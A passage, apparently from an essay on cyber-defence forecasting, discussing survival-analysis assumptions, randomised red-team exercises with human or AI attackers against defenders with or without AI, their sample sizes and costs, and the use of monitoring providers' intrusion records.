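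Medical statisticians have long used more flexible versions of this calculation to handle patients who leave a study before it ends. These versions don't require exponential times, but they do require the two times to be independent. They may not be, because an attacker who notices the defenders responding may encrypt everything at once. Records of real intrusions can't fully distinguish that attacker from one who would have been fast anyway.

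Controlled exercises can test a forecast by measuring both how long an attack takes and how long defenders take to respond. A red team attacks a company's network, and the defenders record when they would have cut the team off but let the attack continue to the end. The organizers could randomly assign each exercise to human or AI attackers, and to defenders with or without AI. To reliably distinguish a 50% chance of stopping the attack from a 67% chance, they would need about 130 exercises in each of the four groups.

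The half with AI attackers would be cheap, because a successful run on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network cost $168 at the median. The 260 human-led exercises would be expensive, because Mandiant's red teams take five to seven days to reach their goal, which adds up to at least 1,300 days of a team's work. Unlike real attackers, the AI attackers would also never have to react to being thrown out of the network.

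Large monitoring services could produce the real-world half of the evidence from records they already have. A provider like CrowdStrike sees the attacks it stops and many of those it misses. It would have to publish data on both and let an outsider check the sample. Evidence that attackers used AI would still be patchy, and undiscovered intrusions would still be missing.
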